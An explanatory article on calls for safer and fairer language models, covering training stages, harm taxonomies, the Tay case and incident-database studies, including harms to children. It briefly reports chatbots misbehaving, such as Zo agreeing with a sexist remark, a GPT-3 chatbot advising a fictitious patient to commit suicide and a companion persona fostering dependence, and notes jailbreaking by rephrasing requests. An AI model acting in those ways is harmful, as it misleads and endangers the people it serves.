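# Calls for safer and fairer language models, and the harms behind them

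## Language models in public use, and what counts as a harm

A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of text, and one that predicts well can also write. Companies offer language models to the public as chatbots, of which OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known, and build them into search engines, office software and customer service. Since about 2020, researchers have asked those companies to make their models safer and fairer. They point to harms such as racist output, false medical advice and help for fraudsters, and argue that many of these harms result from choices people made when building or releasing the model.

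The developer of a language model trains it, and the deployer puts it into a product. OpenAI does both for ChatGPT, while a bank that builds a help desk on OpenAI's model is only a deployer.

### From web text to chatbot

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are the model's weights, or parameters. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, an algorithm adjusts the weights during training when the network makes a mistake, so that it does better. How the model describes nurses or Muslims depends on the training examples and the scoring, both of which the developer chooses, rather than on a rule that someone wrote.

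The first stage is pretraining, in which the network practises prediction on a very large body of text. Many developers do not publish that text, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the text was assembled, starting with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A blocklist removed spam and adult sites, further rules removed pages that were too short, too long or too repetitive, and a classifier kept only pages with English text. This left 38.8 billion documents, which fell to 9.7 billion once duplicates were removed. The final mix is about 76% web pages, 14% academic documents and 7% computer code. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supply 0.04%.

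Some of the choices in this process are easy to miss. The team graded pages for quality with a classifier that had learned to judge quality largely from chatbot conversations and answers to questions. The team chose the proportions of the mix by training many small models on different mixtures and calculating which mixture would do best on a set of test tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that current systems do worse in languages that are rare in their training data, so a developer who keeps only English pages has largely decided, before training starts, which people the model will serve badly.

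Pretraining also takes most of the computing time. Ettinger and colleagues needed 56 days to train their largest model on a cluster of 1,024 specialised chips, and pretraining took about 47 of them. A developer who finds a fault in the finished model therefore has a strong reason to correct it in a later stage rather than repeat pretraining.

A pretrained model is not yet a chatbot. It may respond to a question with five more questions, because web pages often list several in a row. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out that predicting the next word on a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Their paper introduced InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, and its training method became standard.

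The recipe starts with fine-tuning on example answers. OpenAI used a screening test to select 40 contractors and hired them to write good answers to prompts. This stage used about 13,000 prompts, mostly in English, some from the contractors and the rest from OpenAI's customers. At this stage, the developer decides which requests to cover, who writes the answers and what the writers should count as a good answer.

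In the next stage, preference training, contractors ranked several answers that the model had produced to the same prompt. OpenAI used the rankings, on some 33,000 prompts, to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Then the language model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the language model's weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

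Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the procedure fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and OpenAI's own researchers, and not to human values in general. If the people who rank answers share a prejudice, the reward model can learn it and pass it on to the language model. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) identifies skewed or prejudiced preference data as a source of demographic bias and proposes a fairness constraint on the reward model.

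Training recipes have since diverged. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the stages used for several recent open models, and their order varies. OLMo 2 was trained first on example answers, then with direct preference optimisation (a method that learns from preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model), and then with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The developers of Apertus put reinforcement learning before preference optimisation and added a further alignment stage at the end. One version of OLMo 3 skipped training on example answers. A finding about "preference training" in one company's model may therefore not apply to another's.

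The public usually meets a trained model as part of a larger product. Deployers add filters, which check the user's request or the model's reply and block some of them, and standing instructions, which the user does not see and which set a tone or rule out subjects. They also choose the product's name and voice, who may use it, and for what. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) treats such product decisions as causes of harm in their own right. A system that seems human can lead people to overestimate what it can do, and an assistant presented as female can reinforce the stereotype that women's role is to serve others. The paper also treats product decisions as remedies, since a deployer can restrict access to a model or the uses it allows.

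These outer layers are much easier to change than the weights, but also easier to get around. Users can still sometimes extract harmful answers by rephrasing a request or breaking it into small steps, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which recommends combining several safeguards for that reason. If a developer publishes the weights for download, other people can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the model. Filters can also introduce faults. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the data used to train safeguards can be biased, and studies how a model's refusals vary with the social group a request is about.

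### Harm, risk, safety and fairness

A harm is a bad outcome for people, but most tests of language models examine text rather than its effects on people. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) accordingly defines harm as the real-world effect that a test's measurements are meant to approximate. The approximation can be loose. For example, a program that rates sentences for toxicity, meaning insulting, hateful or threatening language, does not measure whether anyone read the sentence or what happened as a result.

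A risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. A chatbot is likely to get a film's release date wrong, but the error is trivial, whereas detailed help with a biological weapon is unlikely but could be catastrophic. The probability and the severity are often guesses. Weidinger and colleagues described 21 risks and marked each as "observed" or "anticipated", depending on whether anyone had yet seen it happen.

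Researchers distinguish two kinds of harm to social groups, a distinction that *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) credits to 2017 work by Barocas and colleagues. Allocational harm deprives members of a group of resources or opportunities, such as jobs, loans or housing. Representational harm stereotypes, demeans or erases a group, which affects how other people see it. The paper's examples of representational harm come from search engines, which returned more pictures of men than of women for "doctor", and pornographic sites for "Black girls" but not for "white girls".

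Rauh and colleagues observe that representational harm often comes before allocational harm, though it can also do damage by itself. For example, if a model associates competence with men and an employer uses it to sort job applications, women can be turned down for jobs because of the stereotype. Allocational harm is hard to study, and none of the benchmarks Rauh and colleagues reviewed measured an unfair distribution of resources directly. They therefore added capability fairness, which is easier to test and measures whether a model performs equally well across groups, or differs only where there is a good justification.

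Some of these harms are visible only across many answers. The sentence "he was a doctor" is harmless on its own, but a model that makes doctors male far more often than not across thousands of stories repeats a stereotype, and people will notice only if they count. A false or demeaning statement about a group can also hurt members who have never used a chatbot.

A safer model carries less risk of harm to anyone. A fairer model does not stereotype or demean social groups, and works about equally well for all of them. The demands for safety and fairness overlap, since a model that produces racist insults fails both, but a developer can meet one without meeting the other.

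InstructGPT was somewhat safer than GPT-3 but, by two measures, no fairer. When the prompt called for respectful answers, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs. Ouyang and colleagues found no significant improvement on Winogender, which tests whether a model links occupations to a gender, or on CrowS-Pairs, which tests whether it prefers stereotyped sentences. A model can also become fairer and still be open to misuse. The method in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* reduced prejudiced answers in three models, but the paper warns that "a fair model can still be misused". For example, a model could treat all customers equally and still write working malware for each of them.

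These demands can also conflict. Weidinger and colleagues warn that measures against toxic language can make a model worse for some social groups. For example, some groups have reclaimed slurs for their own use, and Rauh and colleagues explain that if a developer labels every text containing such a word as harmful, the model learns less of the group's own language. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) raises a similar problem with languages. Safety training tends to make a model somewhat less useful, and because the training centres on English, this loss does not affect speakers of all languages equally.

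### Whose intention?

Inadvertent harm is harm that neither the developer nor the user intended, as when a patient asks a chatbot about a dose, gets a wrong figure and falls ill. Malicious use is the use of a model by someone who intends to harm others, such as a fraudster who has it write a thousand personalised scam messages. Weidinger and colleagues include both users and product developers who set out to cause harm in this category.

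A harm is inadvertent if nobody intended it, but that does not excuse whoever caused it. If a developer knows that a model invents drug doses and releases it anyway, any illness that results is inadvertent because the developer did not intend it, even though it was foreseeable.

The distinction can be tested on a real case, the chatbot Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016 to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. Tay was older than the methods described above and, unlike most present chatbots, kept learning from the people who talked to it. Within a day it was denying the Holocaust and had called Zoë Quinn a whore. Quinn, a game developer, had already been through a long campaign of online abuse. Microsoft took Tay offline.

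In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft apologised for its chatbot Tay's "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets". It blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability, and took full responsibility for not foreseeing this. The BBC's report *Tay* noted that Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, did not say what the vulnerability was. In Fortune, Ingram's *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (2016) offered a partial explanation: Tay was designed to repeat what users said, apparently with no filter on racist terms or common expletives. But Ingram was judging from outside, and Microsoft's own account mentions "a lot of filtering" before the launch, so filters may have existed that did not catch these words. Repetition also doesn't explain all of the posts, since eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes an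 account that began by parroting users and went on to generate charged posts of its own.

By the definitions above, Tay is a case of malicious use, because some users wanted the offensive posts and worked together to get them. It is also a case of inadvertent harm by Microsoft, because the company wanted a popular toy and had made an oversight. One event can involve people with different intentions, and here the difference did not change the insult to Quinn.

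The two halves also call for different remedies. One is to pursue the users, and the other is to build a chatbot that is harder to manipulate. The technology analyst Azeem Azhar, whom Ingram cites, suggested a list of banned terms, a narrower range of replies, or human moderators for the first few days. Microsoft could have done all of these. But there is reason to doubt that a model's behaviour in public depends on the model alone. Microsoft had been running a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, in China, where some 40 million people used it, and the company reported a great experience there. The two systems and the platforms around them may have differed in ways Microsoft did not describe, so the comparison does not show that Chinese users were kinder.

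### The number of people involved

Tay was an experiment that lasted about a day on one social network. Chatbots now reach a sizeable part of humanity. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the number of people using general-purpose AI at almost a billion. By July, OpenAI alone had announced more than a billion active users, according to CTV News. In December, the company said ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users, up from just over 900 million in February, according to Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*.

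The true number of people is probably somewhat lower. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out that someone with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once, which a study by OpenAI also acknowledges. Even so, at this scale a small risk can harm many people. If 1.2 billion people use a chatbot each week and it seriously harms one in a million of them, it harms 1,200 people a week.

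## The calls for safer and fairer models and the harms they name

Calls for safer and fairer models began well before a billion people used chatbots. When OpenAI presented GPT-3 in 2020, its researchers separately discussed two ways the model could do harm. One was deliberate misuse, such as phishing, spam and fraudulent essays. The other was bias, meaning stereotyped or prejudiced text that the model produces because of its training data.

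To judge misuse, the researchers read forums where people discuss malware, fraud and misinformation tactics, and asked professional threat analysts about state-backed groups. People on the forums had talked about misusing language models after OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, but the researchers found few experiments since then and no successful use. To judge bias, they gave the model openings such as "The detective was a" and compared the probabilities of a male and a female word coming next. The male word was more likely for 83% of 388 occupations. When they put "competent" before the occupation, the average bias towards male words grew, while "incompetent" left it almost unchanged.

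Later researchers have kept the split. *LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025) reviews 200 studies and sorts harms mainly by the stage at which they arise, but still gives misuse its own category. The separation makes sense for research, since researchers can't learn from forum posts how a model completes a sentence about detectives. It works less well for a case like Tay, where users deliberately exploited a weakness that Microsoft had left by accident.

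### Harm without bad intent

The year after GPT-3's release, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* whether language models had become too big. Google's BERT had 340 million parameters in 2019, and by early 2021 the company's Switch-C had 1.57 trillion. Developers were also training such models on ever larger collections of web text. Bender and colleagues argued that this practice can do harm even when everyone involved means well.

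Their argument starts with who writes the text on the web. OpenAI collected GPT-2's training text from web pages linked on Reddit, a discussion site. In a 2016 survey, 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Harassment makes large sites unwelcoming to some groups. Some of those people write on blogs instead, but few sites link to these blogs, so the programs that collect web pages are less likely to find them. Developers then filter the text. The makers of one large collection, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, threw out every page that contained any of about 400 words, most related to sex. This probably removed pornography and some hate speech, but the list included "twink", slang for a young gay man, so the filter also discarded pages written by and for gay people. At each step, the text shifts towards people who already dominate public discussion, and a model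 trained on it repeats their prejudices.

The harm also depends on readers, who tend to assume that fluent text has an author who means it. According to Bender and colleagues, a language model has no meaning to convey. They call it a stochastic parrot because it combines words according to how likely they are to occur together ("stochastic" means governed by chance). A stereotype in the text can demean readers from the stereotyped group and strengthen other readers' prejudice. Some of the text also ends up on the web, where developers may collect it to train the next model.

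The parrot description is open to dispute, and it predates the preference training that is now standard. But the argument about harm does not depend on it, because a reader can mistake an error for someone's considered words whatever goes on inside the model. In one of the paper's examples, the harm came from machine translation rather than a chatbot, and required no ill intent. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after machine translation turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew.

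Bender and colleagues treated misuse by bad actors as a separate category of harm. Other researchers had shown that GPT-3 could write in the persona of a conspiracy theorist. Extremists could fill a recruitment forum with such text to make newcomers feel surrounded by like-minded people.

Most of their recommendations concern planning. A team should budget for documentation and collect only as much text as it can document within that budget. Before building anything, it should hold a pre-mortem, in which people imagine that the project has failed and work out why. It should also consult the people the system will affect, including those who will never use it, while the design can still change.

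Bender and colleagues also wanted researchers to consider energy use at the start and to look for methods that do not need ever larger models. They cite Strubell and colleagues, who estimated that training one translation model, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for the average person. They saw this partly as a question of fairness, because rising seas threaten the people of the Maldives, but nobody was building comparable models in Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

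Developers kept building larger models and only partly followed the advice on documentation. Even the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training text, uses far more of it than anyone could know well. It is also uncertain how much the advice would have helped, because Bender and colleagues drew on other people's findings about biased models and did not test whether a model trained on a small, well-documented collection would do less harm.

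### Harm that depends on the conversation

Whether a chatbot's reply is harmful can depend on what it is replying to. "I agree with you!" is usually friendly, but it is harmful as a reply to a racist remark. In *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021) therefore looked at what the system says in context. ("E2E", or end-to-end, describes a chatbot that learns how to reply to messages directly from examples.) They distinguished three effects.

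In the instigator effect, which Dinan and colleagues also call the Tay effect, the system itself produces the harmful content. In a milder example they give, a chatbot called Alana read out a Washington Post article and announced that Santa Claus was "definitely dead". That does no harm unless a child is listening, so whether a sentence is safe can depend on the audience.

In the yea-sayer effect, the user supplies the harmful content and the system goes along with it. When researchers told Zo, another Microsoft chatbot, that women exaggerate their problems at work, Zo replied "Heck women:(". The effect is also called the ELIZA effect, after a 1960s chatbot that reflected users' own words back to them.

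The impostor effect occurs when a system gives unsafe advice while someone's safety is at stake. During a study of voice assistants, a participant told Apple's Siri about taking OxyContin, a strong opioid painkiller, and asked how many drinks would be all right that night. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., and the participant concluded that it was fine to drink until then. The researchers rated the potential harm as death.

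The conversations with Zo and Siri were tests, so they show what could happen to a user, not that anyone was harmed. They are still useful because the three effects need different remedies. Cercas Curry and Rieser, whom Dinan and colleagues cite, trained a simple chatbot on filtered text. It produced less offensive output than before but still responded badly to abuse, sometimes with replies that could be taken as flirting and sometimes by retaliating. Cleaner data can therefore reduce the instigator effect, but the other two require a system that recognises when a user is being hateful or is in danger. This matters because abuse is common. Cercas Curry and Rieser put it at between 5% and 30% of what users say to chatbots.

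Dinan and colleagues also blamed the way developers measured success. Developers usually rated chatbots on how human-like or engaging they were, and a chatbot can do well on both while agreeing with everything users say.

They asked for less than Bender and colleagues wanted. They supplied a set of tests to run before release, so that researchers could make an informed decision about whether and how to release a model. They did not ask researchers to stop building such systems or to remove all risk. They compared the tests to the routine checks that programmers run on software, which can reveal particular errors but cannot prove that there are no others. Clinicians and psychologists have since made their own demands about chatbots' effects on mental health.

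### Sorting the harms by cause and intention

At the end of 2021, Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, gathered these concerns into their list of 21 risks in six areas and gave a mechanism for each area. For each area, the table shows the mechanism, whether the area involves inadvertent harm, malicious use or both, and how many of its risks the researchers marked as observed and how many as only anticipated.

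| Area of risk | How the harm arises | Intention | Observed | Anticipated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | The model accurately reflects unjust or abusive language in its training text | Inadvertent | 4 | 0 |
| Information hazards | The model reveals private or dangerous information that its training text contains or implies | Mixed | 1 | 2 |
| Misinformation harms | The model gives a high probability to false, misleading or poor information | Inadvertent | 3 | 0 |
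| Malicious uses | People use the model to cause harm | Malicious | 0 | 4 |
| Human-computer interaction harms | People deal with the product through conversation, and may trust it as they would a person | Mixed | 1 | 2 |
| Automation, access and environmental harms | Widely used applications benefit some groups more than others | Inadvertent | 2 | 2 |

Weidinger and colleagues use the word "malicious" for only one area, but their examples show that harm in two others can be either deliberate or accidental. A model can reveal a stranger's address to someone who is merely curious, or to a stalker. People tend to disclose more to a chatbot that seems human, and a company can cause this by accident or design the chatbot to collect private details. The harms in the last area are unintended, though some of them, such as carbon emissions, are easy to foresee.

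Language models can discriminate while working as designed, which is awkward for developers. Training rewards accurate imitation of text, so a model that accurately imitates prejudiced text scores well on the developer's own measure. False statements are also difficult to eliminate, because a model could still produce them even if the developer removed every falsehood from the training text. Weidinger and colleagues imagine a model that has learned from two true sentences, one about Leila owning a car and one about Max owning a cat. The model may assign a fairly high probability to "Leila owns a cat" because the sentence fits the pattern.

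The researchers marked 11 risks as observed and 10 as anticipated, with all four malicious uses among the anticipated ones. This matches what OpenAI had found on the forums a year earlier. The labels do not cleanly separate real harm from speculation, because much of the "observed" evidence came from tests. GPT-3 linked "Muslim" with "terrorist" in 23% of test cases, and when medical practitioners tested a chatbot based on GPT-3, it advised a fictitious patient to commit suicide. Real people were affected when Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot, disclosed names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data, which led to a class-action lawsuit.

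The researchers classed disinformation as "anticipated", although there were already warning signs. A student had used GPT-3 to generate a fake blog post that reached the top of Hacker News, a technology site, and few readers noticed that a machine had written it. In 2017, bots had flooded an American government consultation on internet regulation. Presumably the researchers did not count these cases because the student's post was a demonstration and the bots were not large language models.

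A much larger collection now exists. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, extracted 1,725 risks from 74 documents that classify the risks of AI, including but not limited to language models. They coded each risk, where its description allowed, in three ways:

- Cause: whether a human or an AI system brings the risk about, or whether it arises between them or remains unclear.
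- Intent: whether the risk is an expected outcome of pursuing some goal, an unexpected one, or unclear.
- Timing: whether it occurs before or after deployment, or in both periods or at an unspecified time.

A phishing email that a criminal writes with a chatbot would count as human, intentional and after deployment. A wrong drug dose from the same chatbot would count as AI, unintentional and after deployment.

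Thirty-five percent of the risks were intentional, 35% were unintentional, and the rest were unclear. AI systems caused 42% of the risks and humans caused 38%. Most of the risks (62%) occurred after deployment, and 13% occurred before.

The even split reflects what researchers write about and does not show that accidents and attacks are equally common. Each entry is a category in somebody's list, so a risk that appears in twenty lists can count twenty times. Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe the risks are, and counts of real incidents are a separate kind of evidence.

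An "intentional" harm here is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, which need not be malicious. For example, an employer might introduce a chatbot to cut jobs without bearing the staff any ill will. Some entries also attribute the intention to an AI system. The share of malicious use could therefore be well below 35%.

A harm can occur long after its cause, so the small share of risks that occur before deployment is consistent with the view that harms begin with a developer's choices. For example, a stereotype that reaches a user today may come from text that the developer collected two years ago.

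Slattery and colleagues built the collection's seven subject areas by starting from a 2022 version of the DeepMind list and adding what was missing, chiefly failures of AI systems themselves, such as a system that pursues goals in conflict with human ones. The collection is therefore not a fully independent check on that list. A single reviewer coded each risk, so another reviewer might have classified some of them differently.

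### The argument the calls share

None of these researchers sets out a formal argument. But when they ask developers to change a model, they mostly rely on the same four premises:

1. The harm is documented.
2. Its cause is something the developer controls.
3. Changing that cause would reduce the harm at an acceptable cost.
4. The developer is the right party to act.

If all four are true of a harm, the developer should make the change. If one is false, the harm may still deserve attention, but the call needs a different argument or should be addressed to someone else.

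Researchers have documented some harms much better than others. By 2021 they had measured stereotyped output many times but had hardly any evidence of successful misuse. Some calls for safer models do not depend on documented harm. Weidinger and colleagues listed anticipated risks so that developers could act before the harm occurred, which is reasonable for a very severe harm such as a biological attack. However, a developer who acts early may put effort into preventing something that would never have happened, or restrict a useful model because of it.

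Developers often have only partial control over the cause of a harm, because they can choose training text only from what exists. Weidinger and colleagues describe Amazon's attempt to build a system for ranking job applicants from their CVs. The system marked down applications that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Amazon corrected this, but the system still favoured men because the company's past hiring had favoured them. There was too little data on successful female applicants to retrain it, and Amazon gave up the project.

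When someone uses a model maliciously, that person is the immediate cause of the harm. The developer controls a contributing cause, because it decides how capable the model is at the task and who can access it.

Weidinger and colleagues warn that a risk's origin is an imperfect guide to its remedy. Leaks of private data, for example, originate in the training text. Developers can delete private details from that text or use differential privacy, a training method that limits how much a model can reveal about any one record, but both may be impractical for text scraped from the web. Restricting who can use the model, and for what, may be easier, although it leaves the training text unchanged. Similarly, OpenAI made InstructGPT somewhat less toxic than GPT-3 by training it further, without first cleaning the web text that the toxicity came from.

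A partial improvement could sometimes make matters worse. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more hazardous than one that is right half the time, because people will rely on it heavily and stop checking its answers. This is a conjecture, and it leaves out the many people who would get correct answers from the better model. Still, a lower error rate does not by itself prove less harm.

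Whether the trade-off is acceptable depends partly on values. Weidinger and colleagues deliberately left the benefits of language models out of their study, so their list of risks is not enough to decide which remedies are worth their drawbacks. Dinan and colleagues describe a companion chatbot that comforts millions of lonely people and harms a handful. Someone who weighs total benefits against total harms may accept that, while someone who puts individual rights first may not. More testing would better estimate how many people are helped and harmed, but it would not end this disagreement.

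Weidinger and colleagues give mostly practical reasons why developers should be the ones to act. Few organisations have the skill and computing power to train a large model. At the time, few outsiders had access to the underlying models, and new research reached the public too quickly for others to anticipate the risks. The company that trained a model often also built the product that used it. Bender and colleagues add the moral concern that text from a model can enter a conversation without anyone being accountable for it. If the company behind a chatbot does not take responsibility for its output, as a newspaper does for what it prints, probably nobody will.

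Some of these reasons have weakened since 2021. Outsiders can now download and test many models, and deployers other than the developer make decisions that the developer never sees. Even in 2021, Weidinger and colleagues did not think developers could deal with every harm alone. They argued that protecting public debate from misinformation also takes policymakers and civil society. By contrast, a product designer can stop presenting an assistant as a submissive woman without anyone's permission.

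## What incident records show about inadvertent and malicious harm

Lists of possible risks can't show that a harm has happened, but records of real cases can. Since 2016, public databases have recorded more than 9,000 incidents in which AI directly or indirectly caused harm, as Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) note in *Whose Risks Count?*

Most studies draw on three collections of incident records. Contributors send news articles, court filings and other reports to the AI Incident Database, and its editors decide which ones describe an incident. People also review entries in the AIAAIC Repository, which covers incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the third, a monitor of news coverage. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor starts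 from clusters of news articles about the same event. Language models then sort these events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news.

### Incidents involving generative AI

The most detailed study of incidents involving generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video) is *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025). It examined 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, leaving out the OECD's monitor because software compiles it. Two researchers practised on a random tenth of the incidents, then classified the rest independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. For each incident they recorded the type of output, up to two groups of victims, up to two harms, and every contributing failure mode, meaning a way in which the system, its makers or its users brought about the harm.

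| Where the failure arose | Incidents | Share of 499 | Most common failure modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | 301 | 60% | Malicious use (198), undisclosed or unwelcome use (80), improper use (23) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | 24% | Hallucination (56), output that breaks the norms of the situation (36), weakness against manipulative prompts (19) |
| Design | 112 | 22% | Problematic data collection and use (86), poor training data (25) |
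| Release | 9 | 2% | Unanticipated use (6), poor information about the model's limits (3) |

The shares add up to 108% because some incidents involve failures in more than one category. For example, several people submitted court papers that cited cases a chatbot had invented. For these incidents, Li and colleagues recorded both a hallucination by the model and improper use by the person who failed to check its answer. The court would not have received false citations if either failure had been absent.

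Malicious use contributed to 40% of the incidents and hallucination to 11%. Some of the 60% without malicious use still involved deliberate acts. "Undisclosed or unwelcome use" includes students who used a chatbot to cheat, intending to deceive someone. Most of the design failures concern developers who knowingly collected people's data without their informed consent. These cases count as inadvertent harm only in the sense that the students and developers were not trying to hurt anyone.

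An MIT tracker gives similar results. It uses a language model to classify every incident in the AI Incident Database, including those involving AI other than language models. It labels about half of the incidents as intentionally caused, and its largest category is malicious actors, mostly fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. This is only weak confirmation, because Li and colleagues took many of their cases from the same database.

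Fake pictures, videos and voices also contributed heavily to both results. Only 219 of the 499 incidents (44%) involved systems that produce text alone. Hallucination was a common failure mode in these incidents, whereas malicious use was the most common for images, video, audio and systems that combine several types of output. Many of the malicious cases were deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated recordings or images of people. Criminals imitated company executives to steal money, and others made sexual images of people without their knowledge. Li and colleagues do not say how many of the text incidents involved malicious use, but the share was probably below 40%, so the overall figure is a poor guide to what goes wrong with chatbots.

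### Victims who never used the system

Most of the 499 incidents harmed someone who had not used the system. Harms to autonomy, the largest category, were mostly impersonation, and all but one affected people or organisations other than the user. This is almost inevitable with malicious use, since fraudsters usually target other people. Inadvertent harm can also affect people who did not use the system. Editors at several magazines stopped accepting work online because they received so many poor AI-generated submissions, although the senders presumably only wanted to be published.

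Li and colleagues argue that this weakens an ordinary check on dangerous products. People who benefit from a product usually bear some of its risks too, so they have a reason to complain or stop using it. Someone whose face appears in a fake sexual video was never a customer, so she can't put pressure on the developer by leaving. She may have to sue, which is slow and expensive, and the developer loses no business in the meantime.

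When the victims were users or the companies behind the system, hallucination was the most common failure. Testing a model for false answers therefore mainly protects the people who use it. It does much less to protect the target of a deepfake, because the system that made the deepfake did what its user wanted.

The study's findings call for caution, partly because the researchers assumed the worst plausible outcome when a report did not make clear whether anyone had been harmed. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded a woman to have her dog put down, and they treated the decision as a mistake without knowing whether it was. News reports also seldom contain enough detail to establish a cause. Li and colleagues wrote in the first version of the paper that most incidents were "caused by" problems of use, but changed this to "associated with" in the published version.

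Velázquez and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite result in an earlier study of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds. Li and colleagues report that the study found most harms were not malicious, and that the vast majority of incidents harmed the person dealing directly with the system. They attribute the contrast to the technology. A faulty driverless car can injure its passenger but is not much use to a fraudster, while a program that copies voices is very useful for fraud. They also cite Hutiri and colleagues, who studied speech generators and found that most of the harms fell on people other than the user.

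The explanation is plausible, but some of the difference could also come from how each team decided what counted as malicious or as dealing directly with a system. Velázquez and colleagues had language models classify the incidents, whereas Li and colleagues read them.

### Incidents involving children

A larger study, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, October 2026), puts more weight on how companies and institutions deploy AI. It covers 1,331 reported incidents in which AI harmed someone under 18 or credibly could have. The incidents involve all kinds of AI, including video recommendations and robotaxis as well as chatbots. The study describes three cases at length.

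In 2023, students at a secondary school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nudes, which spread through messaging groups. The researchers classified this as malicious use. They argue that safeguards for the app's users could not have protected the girls, who had never used it. This is slightly overstated, because a reliable age check might have stopped the classmates who made the pictures.

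In the second case, a fourteen-year-old boy died by suicide after spending months in a close relationship with a chatbot persona on Character.AI. The researchers blamed a design that encouraged him to rely on the software as if it were a person. A filter that examines one reply at a time can miss this danger because each message may be acceptable by itself.

In the third case, from 2025, a weapons-detection system at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The researchers classified this as a reliability failure, but they add that an ordinary mistake became serious because nobody had to confirm the alarm before armed officers responded.

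Unlike Li and colleagues, Jiao and colleagues assigned only one failure mode to each incident, the one most directly involved in the harm. Their shares therefore add up to 100%, apart from rounding:

- Deployment and governance: 779 incidents (59%), such as offering a system in an unsuitable setting or breaking a rule.
- Misuse: 297 incidents (22%), of which 228 were malicious.
- Model behaviour: 196 incidents (15%), including 47 hallucinations.
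- Privacy and data handling: 59 incidents (4%).

On these figures, malicious use accounts for 17% of incidents, compared with 40% in the study of generative AI. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the 17% figure covers all AI and includes malicious use only when it was the main failure, while the 40% figure covers generative AI and includes malicious use whenever it contributed.

Jiao and colleagues conclude that harm to children is associated with failures of deployment, governance and misuse more often than with defects in the model. This conclusion depends heavily on how they separate deployment failures from model defects. The most common single failure mode, with 398 incidents, was a violation of contextual norms, which they count as a deployment failure. For example, My AI, the chatbot in Snap's messaging app, discussed age-inappropriate subjects with accounts registered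 to 13-year-olds. Calling this a deployment failure makes sense because Snap chose to offer a chatbot to teenagers, but one could just as well say that a model told it is talking to a 13-year-old should change the subject, and that failing to do so is a defect. Li and colleagues also have a category for breaking contextual norms, defined somewhat differently, and they classify it under development rather than deployment.

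Counting all 398 incidents as model behaviour would bring that category to 594 incidents and leave deployment with 381. That would go too far, because some of the 398 involve tools that worked as intended but were used in the wrong place. Still, the ranking of causes depends partly on how they are defined. Choosing the failure closest to the harm also favours whatever happened last, which is usually somebody's use of a product rather than its training.

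To test how consistently they had applied their categories, two of the researchers independently classified the same 150 incidents. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, they scored 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the failure mode. On a similar scale, they scored 0.58 for whether to label an incident "worst-case" because the harm was unconfirmed. By convention, firm conclusions require more than 0.80, so Jiao and colleagues call their findings about failure modes provisional.

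The trained readers disagreed most when separating broken norms from broken rules, and improper use from malicious use. Each pair falls within one of the four groups, so the group totals are probably more reliable than the counts inside them. The distinction between improper and malicious use is also the distinction between inadvertent and intended harm. If two trained readers often disagree about it when reading the same report, a precise percentage for malicious use is somewhat suspect.

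Jiao and colleagues make five recommendations:

- Companies should turn off risky features for minors by default, including intimate roleplay and voice cloning, and check users' ages properly.
- Systems that alter pictures of real people should verify those people's consent.
- Schools and other sensitive settings should use only systems that have passed an assessment designed around children.
- Model developers and deployers should have separate duties.
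- Companies should have to disclose incidents, with details such as the child's age band and whether the child used the system.

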